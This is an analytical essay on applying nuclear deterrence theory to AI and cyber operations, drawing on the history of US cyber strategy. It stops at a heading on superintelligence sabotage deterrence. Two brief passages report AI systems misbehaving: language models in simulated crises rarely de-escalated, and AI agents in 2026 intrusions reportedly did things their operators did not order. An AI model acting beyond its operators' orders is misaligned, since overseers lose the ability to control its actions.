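AI is a general-purpose technology, so "using AI" is not a single act that a state could forbid. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that there is no one "deterrence" and no one "military AI", and that the effects depend on the application. The table gives rough judgements for three very different applications that a state might want to deter: a drone swarm, a system that advises commanders, and an influence or disruption campaign run by AI.

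| Condition | Nuclear attack | Drone swarm | Decision-support system | Influence or disruption campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable act | Yes | Yes, once it strikes | No | Seldom |
| Detection | Near certain | Good for the strike, poor for the preparations | Poor | Late or never |
| Attribution | Good | Usually good | Little to attribute | Often contested |
| Capability to punish | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nothing to punish | Yes, once the culprit is known |
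| Credible threat | Strong for the homeland, weaker for allies | Good, because a response can be in proportion | Poor | Weak |
| Certain and severe damage | Yes | Severe, but less certain | No | Hard to match to the harm |
| Retaliation survives the attack | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Few actors | Yes | No | No | No |

A drone swarm is a group of drones that use software to coordinate and divide up targets, without a pilot for each. It kills people and destroys equipment, so the victim can respond as it would to any other armed attack. Preparations for a swarm attack are much easier to hide. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched what it said were 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the border. People flew most of these drones remotely, so they were not a true swarm, but the same method would suit one. Russia did not see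 the attack coming. Its nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine either, much as Jervis's paradox would predict.

Swarms could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes how drones might constantly watch mobile missile launchers while sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain detect passing submarines. AI would combine the data quickly enough to guide an attack. A government that thought its rival could find its retaliatory forces might feel pressure to use those forces first. This would damage strategic stability, a condition in which no side sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build up its forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) similarly argues that any large gap in AI ability between nuclear rivals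 could weaken deterrence.

A decision-support system sifts intelligence, models scenarios and recommends options to commanders. It fits the conditions for deterrence badly, because a state that installs software in its own headquarters attacks nobody, and its rivals may never find out. The system matters because it can influence the people who make and receive threats. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects this influence to be AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy. Such systems could make leaders better informed, but they could also encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might not question the computer.

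Commanders also cannot assume that a model reasons as deterrence theory expects. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. This figure does not predict how human leaders, who have cities to lose, would behave. Governments have approached the problem mainly through assurance, as when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

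An AI-run influence or disruption campaign meets few of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. It might use thousands of invented personas to inflame a dispute while software agents interfere with a port's booking system. Much of this looks like ordinary political argument or a technical fault. The campaign advances in small steps, like Schelling's child wading into the water, and no single message or failure amounts to an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that attackers could also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible. Even if a government identified the culprit, it would have to choose a fitting punishment without being able to measure the campaign's effect on public opinion. States have had similar trouble with cyber operations. Lonergan finds that great powers have deterred some specific attacks but have struggled to deter malicious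 activity in general.

### When the capability is software

Long points out that capability is usually easier to judge than intention, because part of it consists of tangible things such as weapons. Much of an AI capability is intangible. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot count the copies of a model's weights, and bombing a data centre leaves intact every copy stored elsewhere.

Copying an AI model to many sites helps deterrence because it makes a state harder to disarm. The state can more easily keep the means to retaliate after an attack, provided that some suitable computers also survive. It is harder for the state to prove to a rival that it could retaliate. A state can test a missile in public and still have its other missiles, but if it demonstrates a way into a rival's power grid, the rival will close it. States therefore have reason to keep such capabilities secret,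 and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that a government may not know about the capabilities it needs to deter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that a state announce its red lines, the acts that will bring a response, but keep its response options and intelligence sources secret.

The equipment behind AI is easier to find because data centres, power supplies and chip factories stay in one place. Lonergan thinks a state might influence a rival by credibly threatening them. The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is about whether a state could use such threats to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

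Software is also adaptable. A defender that captures an attacker's AI agent could in principle test how it responds to different defences, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that the attacker may have updated the agent by then, leaving the tests of little value. Engineers needed years to extend a missile's range, while an update can change overnight what a swarm or an intrusion tool does, so estimates of a rival's strength go out of date much faster. Disclosing a tool can also weaken it, since defenders learn from each use.

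Early nuclear strategists also faced uncertain technology, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. Wohlstetter complained that the performance of future missiles was "wildly uncertain" and that the estimated cost of one missile had risen more than fiftyfold in eight years. He also noted that in 1956 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile was unlikely, a view that secret work had already made out of date. Strategists calculated confidently in the 1960s partly because missile technology had settled down and states had begun to count launchers by satellite, whereas AI in 2026 is more like the missile technology of the 1950s.

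Many harmful uses of AI are non-kinetic, meaning they do not use physical force. The damage may be reversible, as when engineers restore a disabled network, or ambiguous, as when false stories circulate before an election that might have had the same result without them. Voters and allies would hesitate to support a military strike in response, and a rival can foresee this.

States used quiet pressure to get around threats of force long before computers. Schelling described how French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and declared that they would treat any attempt to move them as hostile. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Nobody was hurt, and the French had no attack to resist. AI could make this kind of pressure easier to apply. A victim can also use it to answer a reversible harm with a reversible penalty.

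Private companies complicate each of these steps. Governments owned and controlled the missiles of the Cold War, but AI firms own most of the leading models. *AI Security Priorities* concludes that a deterrence policy must set out how government and industry will coordinate. Lonergan adds that firms could be either instruments or targets of a deterrent policy, and that their interests may differ from those of the government making the threat. In a covert campaign, the best evidence may be in a company's logs, and a company that fears losing customers could be slow to report an intrusion. A state could also punish a rival for something that a firm did without the rival's knowledge.

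Assurance is also harder with AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it would not abuse a decisive AI advantage. One idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically on credible evidence of misconduct. If officials can halt the penalty, the powerful state may find a way to escape it, but if they cannot, a false report could be disastrous.

### The arithmetic of a threat

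A simple inequality brings the conditions together. Suppose a state, the challenger, is considering a forbidden act that would bring it a benefit *B*. Let *d* be the chance that the victim detects the act, *a* the chance that it then identifies the culprit with enough confidence to respond, *r* the chance that it carries out its threat, and *C* the cost of that response to the challenger. The threat deters if

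*d* × *a* × *r* × *C* > *B*.

The left side is the punishment the challenger expects on average. All five quantities are the challenger's own estimates, so a victim that would certainly retaliate does not deter a challenger who thinks the victim is bluffing. Criminologists reason similarly. Geerken and Gove, in *Deterrence*, treat criminal deterrence as a message to would-be offenders that the authorities will probably detect a crime and catch and punish the offender. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important influence on what people do.

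The numbers in the next table are illustrative, and the units of cost and benefit are arbitrary.

| Case | *d* | *a* | *r* | *C* | Expected cost | *B* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | Yes |
| Covert AI campaign | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 50 | No |
| Same campaign, larger threat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Larger threat, believed less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 600 | 24 | 50 | No |

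The nuclear threat works even though the challenger sees only a 30 percent chance that it is real. A 6 percent chance would still be enough, which is why American strategists could accept French doubts. In the covert case, the challenger sees a 50 percent chance that the threat is real, but the challenger will probably escape detection or blame, and the punishment is modest.

A government that has learned deterrence from the nuclear age will be tempted to threaten something worse. Raising the penalty from 100 to 600 would solve the problem if the challenger believed the new threat as readily as the old one, but it probably will not, because 600 is far out of proportion to the offence. If belief falls to 0.2, the expected penalty is only 24, which is more than the earlier 10 but too little to stop the challenger. At that level of belief the victim would have to threaten a penalty above 1,250,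 which is worse than nuclear retaliation in the same example, and the challenger would believe that even less. This is the most direct way in which copying the logic of nuclear punishment could lead a government towards escalatory policy.

Schelling noted that tanks sent to control a riot may fail to keep the crowd off because using them "threaten[s] too much", so their crews relied on a mildly electrified bumper. But he also argued that a trip-wire can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works the explosion never happens. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that automated nuclear systems might make threats believable that otherwise would not be. However, a trip-wire is set off by the intruder. When a victim misses most campaigns and misjudges the source of others, automatic punishment would seldom reach the culprit and would sometimes hit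 a bystander.

Mistaken blame weakens deterrence further, which is Schelling's point about assurance. Suppose a challenger that does nothing still has a one-in-ten chance of being blamed for someone else's campaign. With *r* at 0.5 and *C* at 600, its expected loss is 30 if it holds back and 60 if it attacks. Restraint therefore saves it only 30, less than the 50 it would gain by attacking.

The model assumes that the challenger keeps its gain even when punished, but a formula by Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, assumes that the aggressor gains only if no one retaliates. Putting the same figures into George's formula changes none of the four verdicts. A larger weakness is that the model treats its factors as independent, although a government unsure of the culprit is also less willing to retaliate. Allowing for this would make the covert case look worse.

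### Deterrence without nuclear conditions

Defenders of deterrence can reply that the nuclear case was the exception. Long quotes a speech in Thucydides, from the fifth century BC, in which a Syracusan leader says that men who fear each other think twice before attacking. Police deter some burglars even though many burglaries go unsolved. Michael Mazarr of RAND identified 12 variables that govern whether deterrence succeeds, according to NSI's *Speaker* (2018), a summary of his talk. A state that falls short on one condition may make up for it on another.

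Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* calls the nuclear analogy misleading for this reason. Nye compares much hostile cyber activity to crime, which states deter imperfectly. Besides punishment, he lists three ways to prevent harm: denial; entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two economies depend on each other; and norms, which mean that an attack would damage a state's reputation. He also notes that states can punish a cyberattack by other means. A government could answer an AI campaign with sanctions or criminal charges, threats that rivals find easier to believe than missile strikes.

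Denial helps most where attribution is poor, because a defence works without identifying the attacker. In the covert example, the challenger expects a punishment of 10 and a gain of 50. If better defences cut its chance of success below 20 percent, the expected gain falls below 10, and the original modest threat is enough. Denial is weaker when software lets a challenger try again every night and lose almost nothing by failing. Such a challenger may accept a low chance of success, so defenders also have to make it lose more with each failure, for example by exposing the tools it used.

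Ambiguity can also deter. Schelling accepted that most commitments are unclear in their details and that rivals will probe them. He thought a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable might discourage probing, and he compared this to a booby trap placed at random. This offers some deterrence against a vaguely defined offence such as political interference, but it also increases the risk that a rival unknowingly crosses a line.

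*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI systems able to process large amounts of complex information could help investigators trace attacks. If the probabilities of detection and attribution in the covert example both rose to 0.8, a threatened punishment of only 200, which the challenger gave a 0.5 chance of being carried out, would produce an expected cost of 64, enough to deter. But the paper also warns that attackers may all use similar tools or imitate one another's style, and it leaves the overall effect on attribution open.

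AI also affects conventional (non-nuclear) deterrence. Lonergan finds that autonomy, speed and precision can both strengthen and weaken it. Fast, autonomous weapons make a threatened strike harder to stop, so the threat becomes more believable. They also weaken assurance, since a rival that complies may doubt that anyone can still call the strike off. Better information about an enemy's intentions and strength should prevent some miscalculation, if the algorithms are reliable. She also cites Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve military deception instead, which could keep nuclear forces hidden and nuclear deterrence intact.

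On land, cheap drones and sensors plausibly favour denial, because an invader has to move and gather its forces while the defender can often stay dispersed. An attacker who expects heavy losses before reaching the border has less reason to invade. But the Ukrainian raid on the bomber bases shows that cheap drones can also favour a surprise attack on expensive aircraft parked in the open. Researchers do not yet have enough combat evidence to say which effect will be larger. Horowitz likewise says the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to assess empirically. He expects states that are more confident in their ability to retaliate to be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI.

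Lonergan's most useful distinction for policy is between deterring a rival from developing an AI capability and deterring it from using one in a particular way. Development is hard to define and observe, and a state that expects an enormous advantage from it may accept severe punishment. Specific uses are easier to deter. For example, a government can say that it will treat an AI agent closing a port exactly as it would treat sabotage by people. The threat is then proportionate to the harm, and rivals can judge from past cases whether the government means it.

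## What happened when deterrence was applied to cyber operations?

American officials spent more than a decade trying to deter hostile hacking before anyone proposed MAIM. A cyber operation uses software to spy on, steal from, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. Such operations resemble the hardest AI cases in most of the ways that matter to deterrence. Engineers can quickly rewrite the code, attackers can hide behind other people's machines, companies own most of the networks, and few operations physically hurt anyone. Cyber strategy is therefore the closest available test of what happens when governments apply nuclear ideas to software.

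### How nuclear language entered cyber policy

Talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" began in the 1990s, according to Nye. The American director of national intelligence still did not list malicious cyber activity among the major threats to the country in 2007, but ranked it first in 2015.

Defense Secretary Leon Panetta (2012) gave the best-known warning in a speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*. He described attackers who could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, would be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Garamone (2012) reported in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* that he had used the phrase many times before, including in testimony to Congress. A critic dismissed the speech as "heated rhetoric" in Brookings'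 *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*.

Pearl Harbor was a conventional attack, but Panetta drew on deterrence theory to answer the threat. He told potential attackers that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable, which is deterrence by punishment. He also said they would be less likely to attack if they expected strong defences to defeat them, which is deterrence by denial. He wanted the option of acting first against an imminent attack that would kill Americans or cause serious physical destruction.

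*The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (Cirenza, 2016) collects examples of other officials comparing cyber weapons to nuclear ones. Admiral Mike Mullen called cyber weapons the "single biggest existential threat" in 2011. At his confirmation hearings as secretary of state in 2013, John Kerry called the cyber threat "the 21st century nuclear weapons equivalent". China's chief of general staff, Fang Fenghui, said that the effects of uncontrolled internet insecurity could be no less than those of a nuclear bomb. When the Pentagon set up Cyber Command in 2009, it also placed the command under Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the United States applied a nuclear deterrence framework to cyberspace without appreciating what is unique about it.

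Official cyber doctrine at first drew less on nuclear deterrence than the speeches did. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn observed in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. He concluded that deterrence would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation, and the Pentagon's 2011 cyber strategy also put defence first. Critics then accused the Obama administration of having no deterrence strategy, and the Pentagon gave retaliation more weight in its 2015 strategy. People also used the language of deterrence to argue for more offensive weapons. Geist's *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* quotes an admiral who asked a committee how to increase capacity "on the offensive side to get to that point of deterrence".

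### Why the comparison fitted badly

Cirenza's criticism grew out of work at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). He accepted that the comparison with nuclear weapons was tempting, because the most powerful cyber weapons could in theory do catastrophic damage, cross the world quickly and defeat almost any defence, and in 2016 only the most technically competent states seemed able to use them to strategic effect. But he argued that cyber weapons lacked three features that had made nuclear weapons a stable deterrent.

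The first was destructiveness. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, was the largest known cyber weapon to have caused physical damage, and it broke about a thousand centrifuges. As of 2016, it was generally accepted that no one had died as a direct result of a cyberattack.

Cyber weapons are also less certain to work than nuclear warheads. Each depends on a particular weakness, and an administrator who fixes that weakness overnight can make the weapon useless. An attack that does get through may achieve nothing, or may spread to systems the attacker never meant to touch. A state that threatens massive retaliation by cyber means therefore cannot be sure it can carry out the threat.

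The third was a shared body of thought. Strategists in government, universities and think tanks had argued about nuclear weapons in public for decades, so each side had some idea how the other reasoned. Cyber capabilities are mostly secret. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Cirenza that nobody had begun to write the cyber equivalent of Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*.

Cirenza considered whether officials used the analogy to inflate budgets, but thought it more likely that leaders who had grown up before the digital age were using concepts they knew. He feared that the analogy created an illusion of security, and that a government which wrongly believed it had deterred a major attack would be unprepared for one. He did not claim that the analogy caused escalation. He thought it might one day hold, but only if societies depended much more on vulnerable systems, the most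 powerful weapons stayed in a few hands, their effects were reliable, and the states that had them agreed on how to use them. Cirenza and Taubman (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Analogy Between Nuclear and Cyber Deterrence*, had also expected that the comparison might become more credible and need re-evaluation.

### Constant intrusion and no catastrophe

The catastrophe that Panetta described has not happened. Pijpers and Arnold, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, contrast its absence with the millions of intrusions that target finance, healthcare and infrastructure every day. Most intrusions are trivial. Most of the serious ones are espionage, in which the intruder copies information and leaves the system running. Nye also lists prominent attacks up to 2016 that caused significant disruption or destruction:

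| Year | Target | Effect | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Estonia | Disrupted internet access for several weeks | Russia |
| 2008 | Georgia | Interfered with defence communications during an invasion | Russia |
| 2010 | Iran's enrichment plant | Destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges | United States and Israel |
| 2012 | Saudi Aramco | Destroyed some 30,000 computers | Iran |
| 2012–13 | American banks | Disrupted online services | Iran |
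| Repeated | South Korean networks | Penetrated and disrupted them | North Korea |
| 2014 | Sony Pictures | Damaged machines, data and reputations | North Korea |
| 2015 | Ukraine's power grid | Cut power to 225,000 users for three to six hours | Russia |
| 2016 | Democratic Party in the United States | Published embarrassing emails during an election | Russia |

Nye says all of these could count as failures of deterrence, although each had only modest effects on national security. The list ends before 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States blamed Russia and imposed sanctions.

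Attribution was as hard as Lynn expected, though not impossible. Many observers blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. After the attack on Sony, the US government at first held back its evidence against North Korea, and many technical experts did not believe the accusation. Their doubts eased when a leak showed that American spies had access to North Korean networks, but it also exposed the intelligence source. A nuclear power would rarely have to give up such a source to convince the public who had attacked it.

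### Dissuasion or persistence

By 2017 scholars broadly agreed that nuclear-style punishment could not prevent most hostile hacking, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

Nye, who compares much hacking to crime, wanted to widen the concept of deterrence and drop the nuclear standard of total prevention. His four means of dissuasion (punishment, denial, entanglement and norms) work on different actors. Good defences stop many criminals and weak states, but a major intelligence service will get through most of them, given time. Economic entanglement means China would damage its own economy if it crippled America's, but North Korea trades too little to be deterred this way. Norms have to protect targets rather than ban weapons, because a weapon and a legitimate tool can differ by one line of code, and nobody could verify a ban on possessing such code. In 2015 a group of government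 experts at the United Nations therefore focused on putting certain civilian targets off limits.

His best evidence concerns Chinese theft of commercial secrets. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and raised the possibility of further sanctions in the summer of 2015. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. China had previously refused to treat commercial espionage as separate from other espionage. Sceptics pointed out that some Chinese theft continued. Still, the threat was proportionate and concerned one practice that both sides could identify, and China changed at least its declared policy in response.

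Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, proposed a different strategy altogether. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, summarises the reasoning:

1. Deterrence tries to avoid contact between opponents by threatening force.
2. On interconnected networks, opponents are always in contact, and there are no physical borders for them to stay behind.
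3. Networks and the data on them change constantly, so whoever keeps operating gains an advantage over whoever waits.
4. Skilled operators can hide who they are, which leaves the victim without an obvious target for punishment.
5. Many operations do serious strategic harm without resembling an armed attack, so they do not trigger the threat.

If all this is right, a state that waits for an attack worth punishing will gradually lose ground. Fischerkeller and Harknett instead recommended "cyber persistence", operating continuously against adversaries to gain an advantage and, over time, to establish what counts as acceptable behaviour. "I am fighting a paradigm," Harknett said in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), aware of how entrenched deterrence thinking was.

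The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fischerkeller argues that deterrence cannot be the dominant strategy, which leaves room for it against the worst attacks, and Nye (2019) called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal". They differ on how to judge small losses. A country can tolerate some theft and disruption if they are like crime, but if they add up to a shift in national power, tolerating them means slowly losing ground to rivals.

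### From restraint to "defend forward"

The American government adopted much of the persistence argument in 2018. Cyber Command announced that it would pursue "persistent engagement", and the Pentagon adopted "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, including inside foreign networks, before it reaches American ones. Cyber Command also left Strategic Command that year and became a full command. In an early operation around the time of the November 2018 congressional elections, it cut the internet connection of a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns, according to the Washington Post.

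This history complicates the claim that nuclear thinking makes policy escalatory. Critics of cyber deterrence blamed the nuclear framework for too much restraint. An article in The Cipher Brief criticised the "Doctrine of Restraint" in the 2015 strategy, which relied on the hope that adversaries would respond in kind. When officials moved away from the Cold War model, they authorised more offensive operations.

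The Biden administration kept both concepts, and the second Trump administration went further. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reported that a seven-page national strategy was released on 6 March. The strategy's first priority is to "shape adversary behavior", and it commits the government to defeating adversaries before they breach American networks. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), James Lewis calls the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption a major departure from earlier strategies. In the same collection, Erica Lonergan sees it as part of a pattern that began in 2018. She finds a growing consensus in the United States that officials should worry less about escalation in cyberspace.

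Deterrence remained in the doctrine. Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes an offensive approach meant to "defeat and deter" adversaries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* likens the strategy's first priority to the "layered cyber deterrence" recommended by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress named after President Eisenhower's 1953 review of Cold War strategy. Lonergan thinks the relationship between deterrence and persistent engagement remains confused. Imposing consequences on attackers is meant to change their behaviour, while breaking their tools works even if they don't change their minds.

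Other measures followed in 2026. An August presidential memorandum allows vetted private companies to conduct offensive operations against foreign cybercriminal organisations, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). In early September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a military strategy built around offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. Denial got more attention in October, when the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a plan to remove adversaries' footholds from critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*).

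It is unclear whether eight years of persistent engagement have made networks safer. Cyber Command says its goal is to improve security and stability. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) argues that such operations may impose costs on adversaries but are unlikely to bring long-term stability. One reason to share this doubt is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. An intruder who enters a foreign network to watch for attacks could also use that access to launch one, and the network's owner often cannot tell from the code which the intruder intends.

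### A nuclear threat against non-nuclear attacks

The clearest candidate for an escalatory transfer from nuclear strategy is the idea of answering a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could answer a cyberattack in kind but that nuclear weapons "would remain the ultimate response and anchor the deterrence ladder". Nye, writing before the Trump administration took office, counted nuclear weapons among the responses American policy allowed. The administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 brought the idea to public attention. Many readers took it to leave open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, and critics feared these could include a devastating cyberattack.

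On that reading, the policy lowers the level of harm at which a nuclear war could begin. It also threatens nuclear retaliation for a kind of attack whose author is often hard to identify, and a mistake like the one over JPMorgan Chase would be disastrous if the response were nuclear. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2000 that a leader who threatens nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks may feel bound to carry it out to protect the country's credibility. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks.

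Defenders can answer that threatening a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack is an old part of American policy. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe with conventional forces. Defenders can also argue that a state planning to kill thousands of people by sabotaging power or water systems should not be able to assume that it will avoid a nuclear response because it used a different weapon.

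The inequality from the discussion of deterrence shows that a nuclear threat can deter few cyber operations. Suppose nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker an illustrative 1,000, the attack would bring a benefit of 50, and a covert campaign has a 0.4 chance of detection and a 0.5 chance of attribution. The threat would work only if the attacker saw more than a 25 percent chance of nuclear retaliation once identified. Nobody would believe retaliation for stolen data was that likely. A catastrophic attack is different because the victim would certainly notice it and would search much harder for the culprit. With detection certain and attribution at 0.8, a perceived chance of just over 6 percent would be enough. A nuclear threat might therefore help deter the very worst attacks, but it is useless against the campaigns that have occurred.

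No attack has come close to testing the threat, so there is no evidence that the Review either deterred a catastrophe or caused a crisis. Critics infer the risk of escalation from the Review's logic. Less severe hostile activity has continued. Mangalorean's *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war*, a report on a 2026 Senate hearing, quotes the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, Katherine Sutton, as saying that adversaries are now "pre-positioning disruptive capabilities inside our nation’s critical infrastructure". She gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state.

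### Do cyber operations escalate?

The question of whether a cyber operation provokes the victim to use armed force is easy to confuse with the question of whether cyber operations themselves become more frequent or more damaging.

The limited evidence on whether cyberattacks provoke armed retaliation is reassuring. Nye lists nine cases and describes none as leading the victim to retaliate militarily. The cyberattacks on Georgia accompanied an invasion but did not cause it. Iran's cyberattacks on American banks were probably retaliation for Stuxnet, if analysts are right about the motive. But nine cases are too few to show that armed retaliation is rare. Even if each attack had a 28 percent chance of provoking an armed response, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in nine. Nye also chose prominent attacks that became public, so his list is not a representative sample of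 all operations. In one exception outside his list, Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

The volume of activity is better evidence. General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, told the same Senate hearing that it had conducted more than 8,000 missions in 2025, up 25 percent from 2020. If one in a thousand had provoked an armed attack on the United States, there would have been about eight such attacks in 2025, but none has been publicly reported. This evidence is limited because an unknown number of the missions were defensive or went unnoticed by the adversary, and an unnoticed operation cannot provoke anyone.

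Several things could explain this restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, political scientists who study cyber conflict between states, suggest that governments fear retaliation and drawing in third parties, are unsure how much collateral damage they would cause, and worry that malicious code will spread and that others will copy it. Victims can also repair most of the damage, which gives their leaders time and a reason to respond less forcefully. Martin Libicki of RAND doubts that striking first with cyber weapons brings an advantage, because lasting and decisive damage is hard to achieve.

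None of this shows what would happen in a crisis between nuclear powers. Nye stresses that there is little evidence about cyber operations in a major war, because nobody has fought a full-scale cyberwar. The worst case is an intrusion into a nuclear state's warning or command systems. The intrusion would have to stay secret to be useful, and a state that discovered it might fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

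There is more evidence of escalation within cyberspace. Cyber Command runs more missions every year, and Sutton said adversaries were shifting from stealing information to preparing disruption, so they could delay American deployments and cause chaos in a crisis. This counts as a rise in intensity even without armed conflict. Nobody has shown that persistent engagement caused the rise, which could equally be a reason for the policy.

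### The case that deterrence worked

Supporters of deterrence draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Russia and China reportedly placed malicious code in the American power grid years ago, and neither has used it to cause a blackout. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." An attack that killed Americans would justify a military response under the laws of war. On this view, the constant espionage and minor disruption are what the stability–instability paradox predicts, because rivals who are afraid to attack each other seriously turn to lesser methods.

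The pattern of targets offers some support for deterrence. Attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons or alliance guarantee, but not in the United States. Nye finds a similar pattern in the Second World War, when Japan used chemical weapons against China but Hitler did not use them against Britain or the United States, which could have retaliated.

Other evidence suggests that restraint often had causes besides deterrence. According to former American officials, uncertainty about damage and the laws of war may have kept the United States from using cyber weapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011. Neither country could have retaliated seriously. Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine, which is reason enough to attack its grid. The 2016 American election shows how hard it is to tell whether deterrence worked. Obama warned Putin in September,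 and Washington sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

Fear of retaliation probably helped prevent a catastrophic cyberattack, but so did the difficulty of mounting one and the small gain it offered in peacetime. Borrowed nuclear doctrine probably contributed little, because potential attackers had to fear American military and economic power as a whole, which would have existed without the nuclear analogy.

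### What the record predicts for AI

If AI follows the cyber pattern, threats of retaliation will do most to prevent acts that leaders already treat as war, such as a mass-casualty attack on infrastructure. They will do little to stop rivals' constant theft of model weights, influence campaigns and quiet probing of a port's computers. The 2015 agreement suggests that states can achieve more by defining a single such practice and threatening a proportionate penalty for it.

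When threats failed, American officials moved from restraint to constant operations in foreign networks within seven years of the 2011 strategy, and in 2026 they brought in private companies. A government that finds it cannot deter hostile uses of AI may likewise decide to disrupt rivals' systems continuously, even if it does not think of AI in nuclear terms.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could break the parallel. A shortage of skilled people has limited the number and complexity of cyber operations, and agents loosen that limit. In October 2026 DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reported that a US Army task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents, including network analysts. Cyber Command's General William Hartman said in The Hans India's *Pentagon sells 'Cyber Command 2.0' overhaul*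 that AI was speeding up threat detection and automating some defences. If defenders benefit more than attackers, denial could work better against AI-run attacks than it has against human ones.

Agents could also remove some of the reasons for restraint. Attackers have held back partly because they could not predict what their code would do in a complicated network. An agent that maps the network and adapts as it goes would make the effects more predictable, so an attack on a power grid would seem less risky. But agents may also do things their operators did not order, as the intrusions of 2026 suggested. A victim could correctly trace an attack to a rival country's agent and still be wrong to treat it as a decision by that country's government.

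## Can threats of sabotage deter a rival from building superintelligence?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that the United States should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, stay competitive, and deter any state from trying to monopolise superintelligence. It calls the deterrent part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

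The United States mostly tried to deter hackers by threatening to punish them after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would instead threaten to make a rival's attempt to build superintelligence fail, so MAIM begins as deterrence by denial. It also has to deter rivals from pursuing something much more tempting than stolen data.

### The argument step by step

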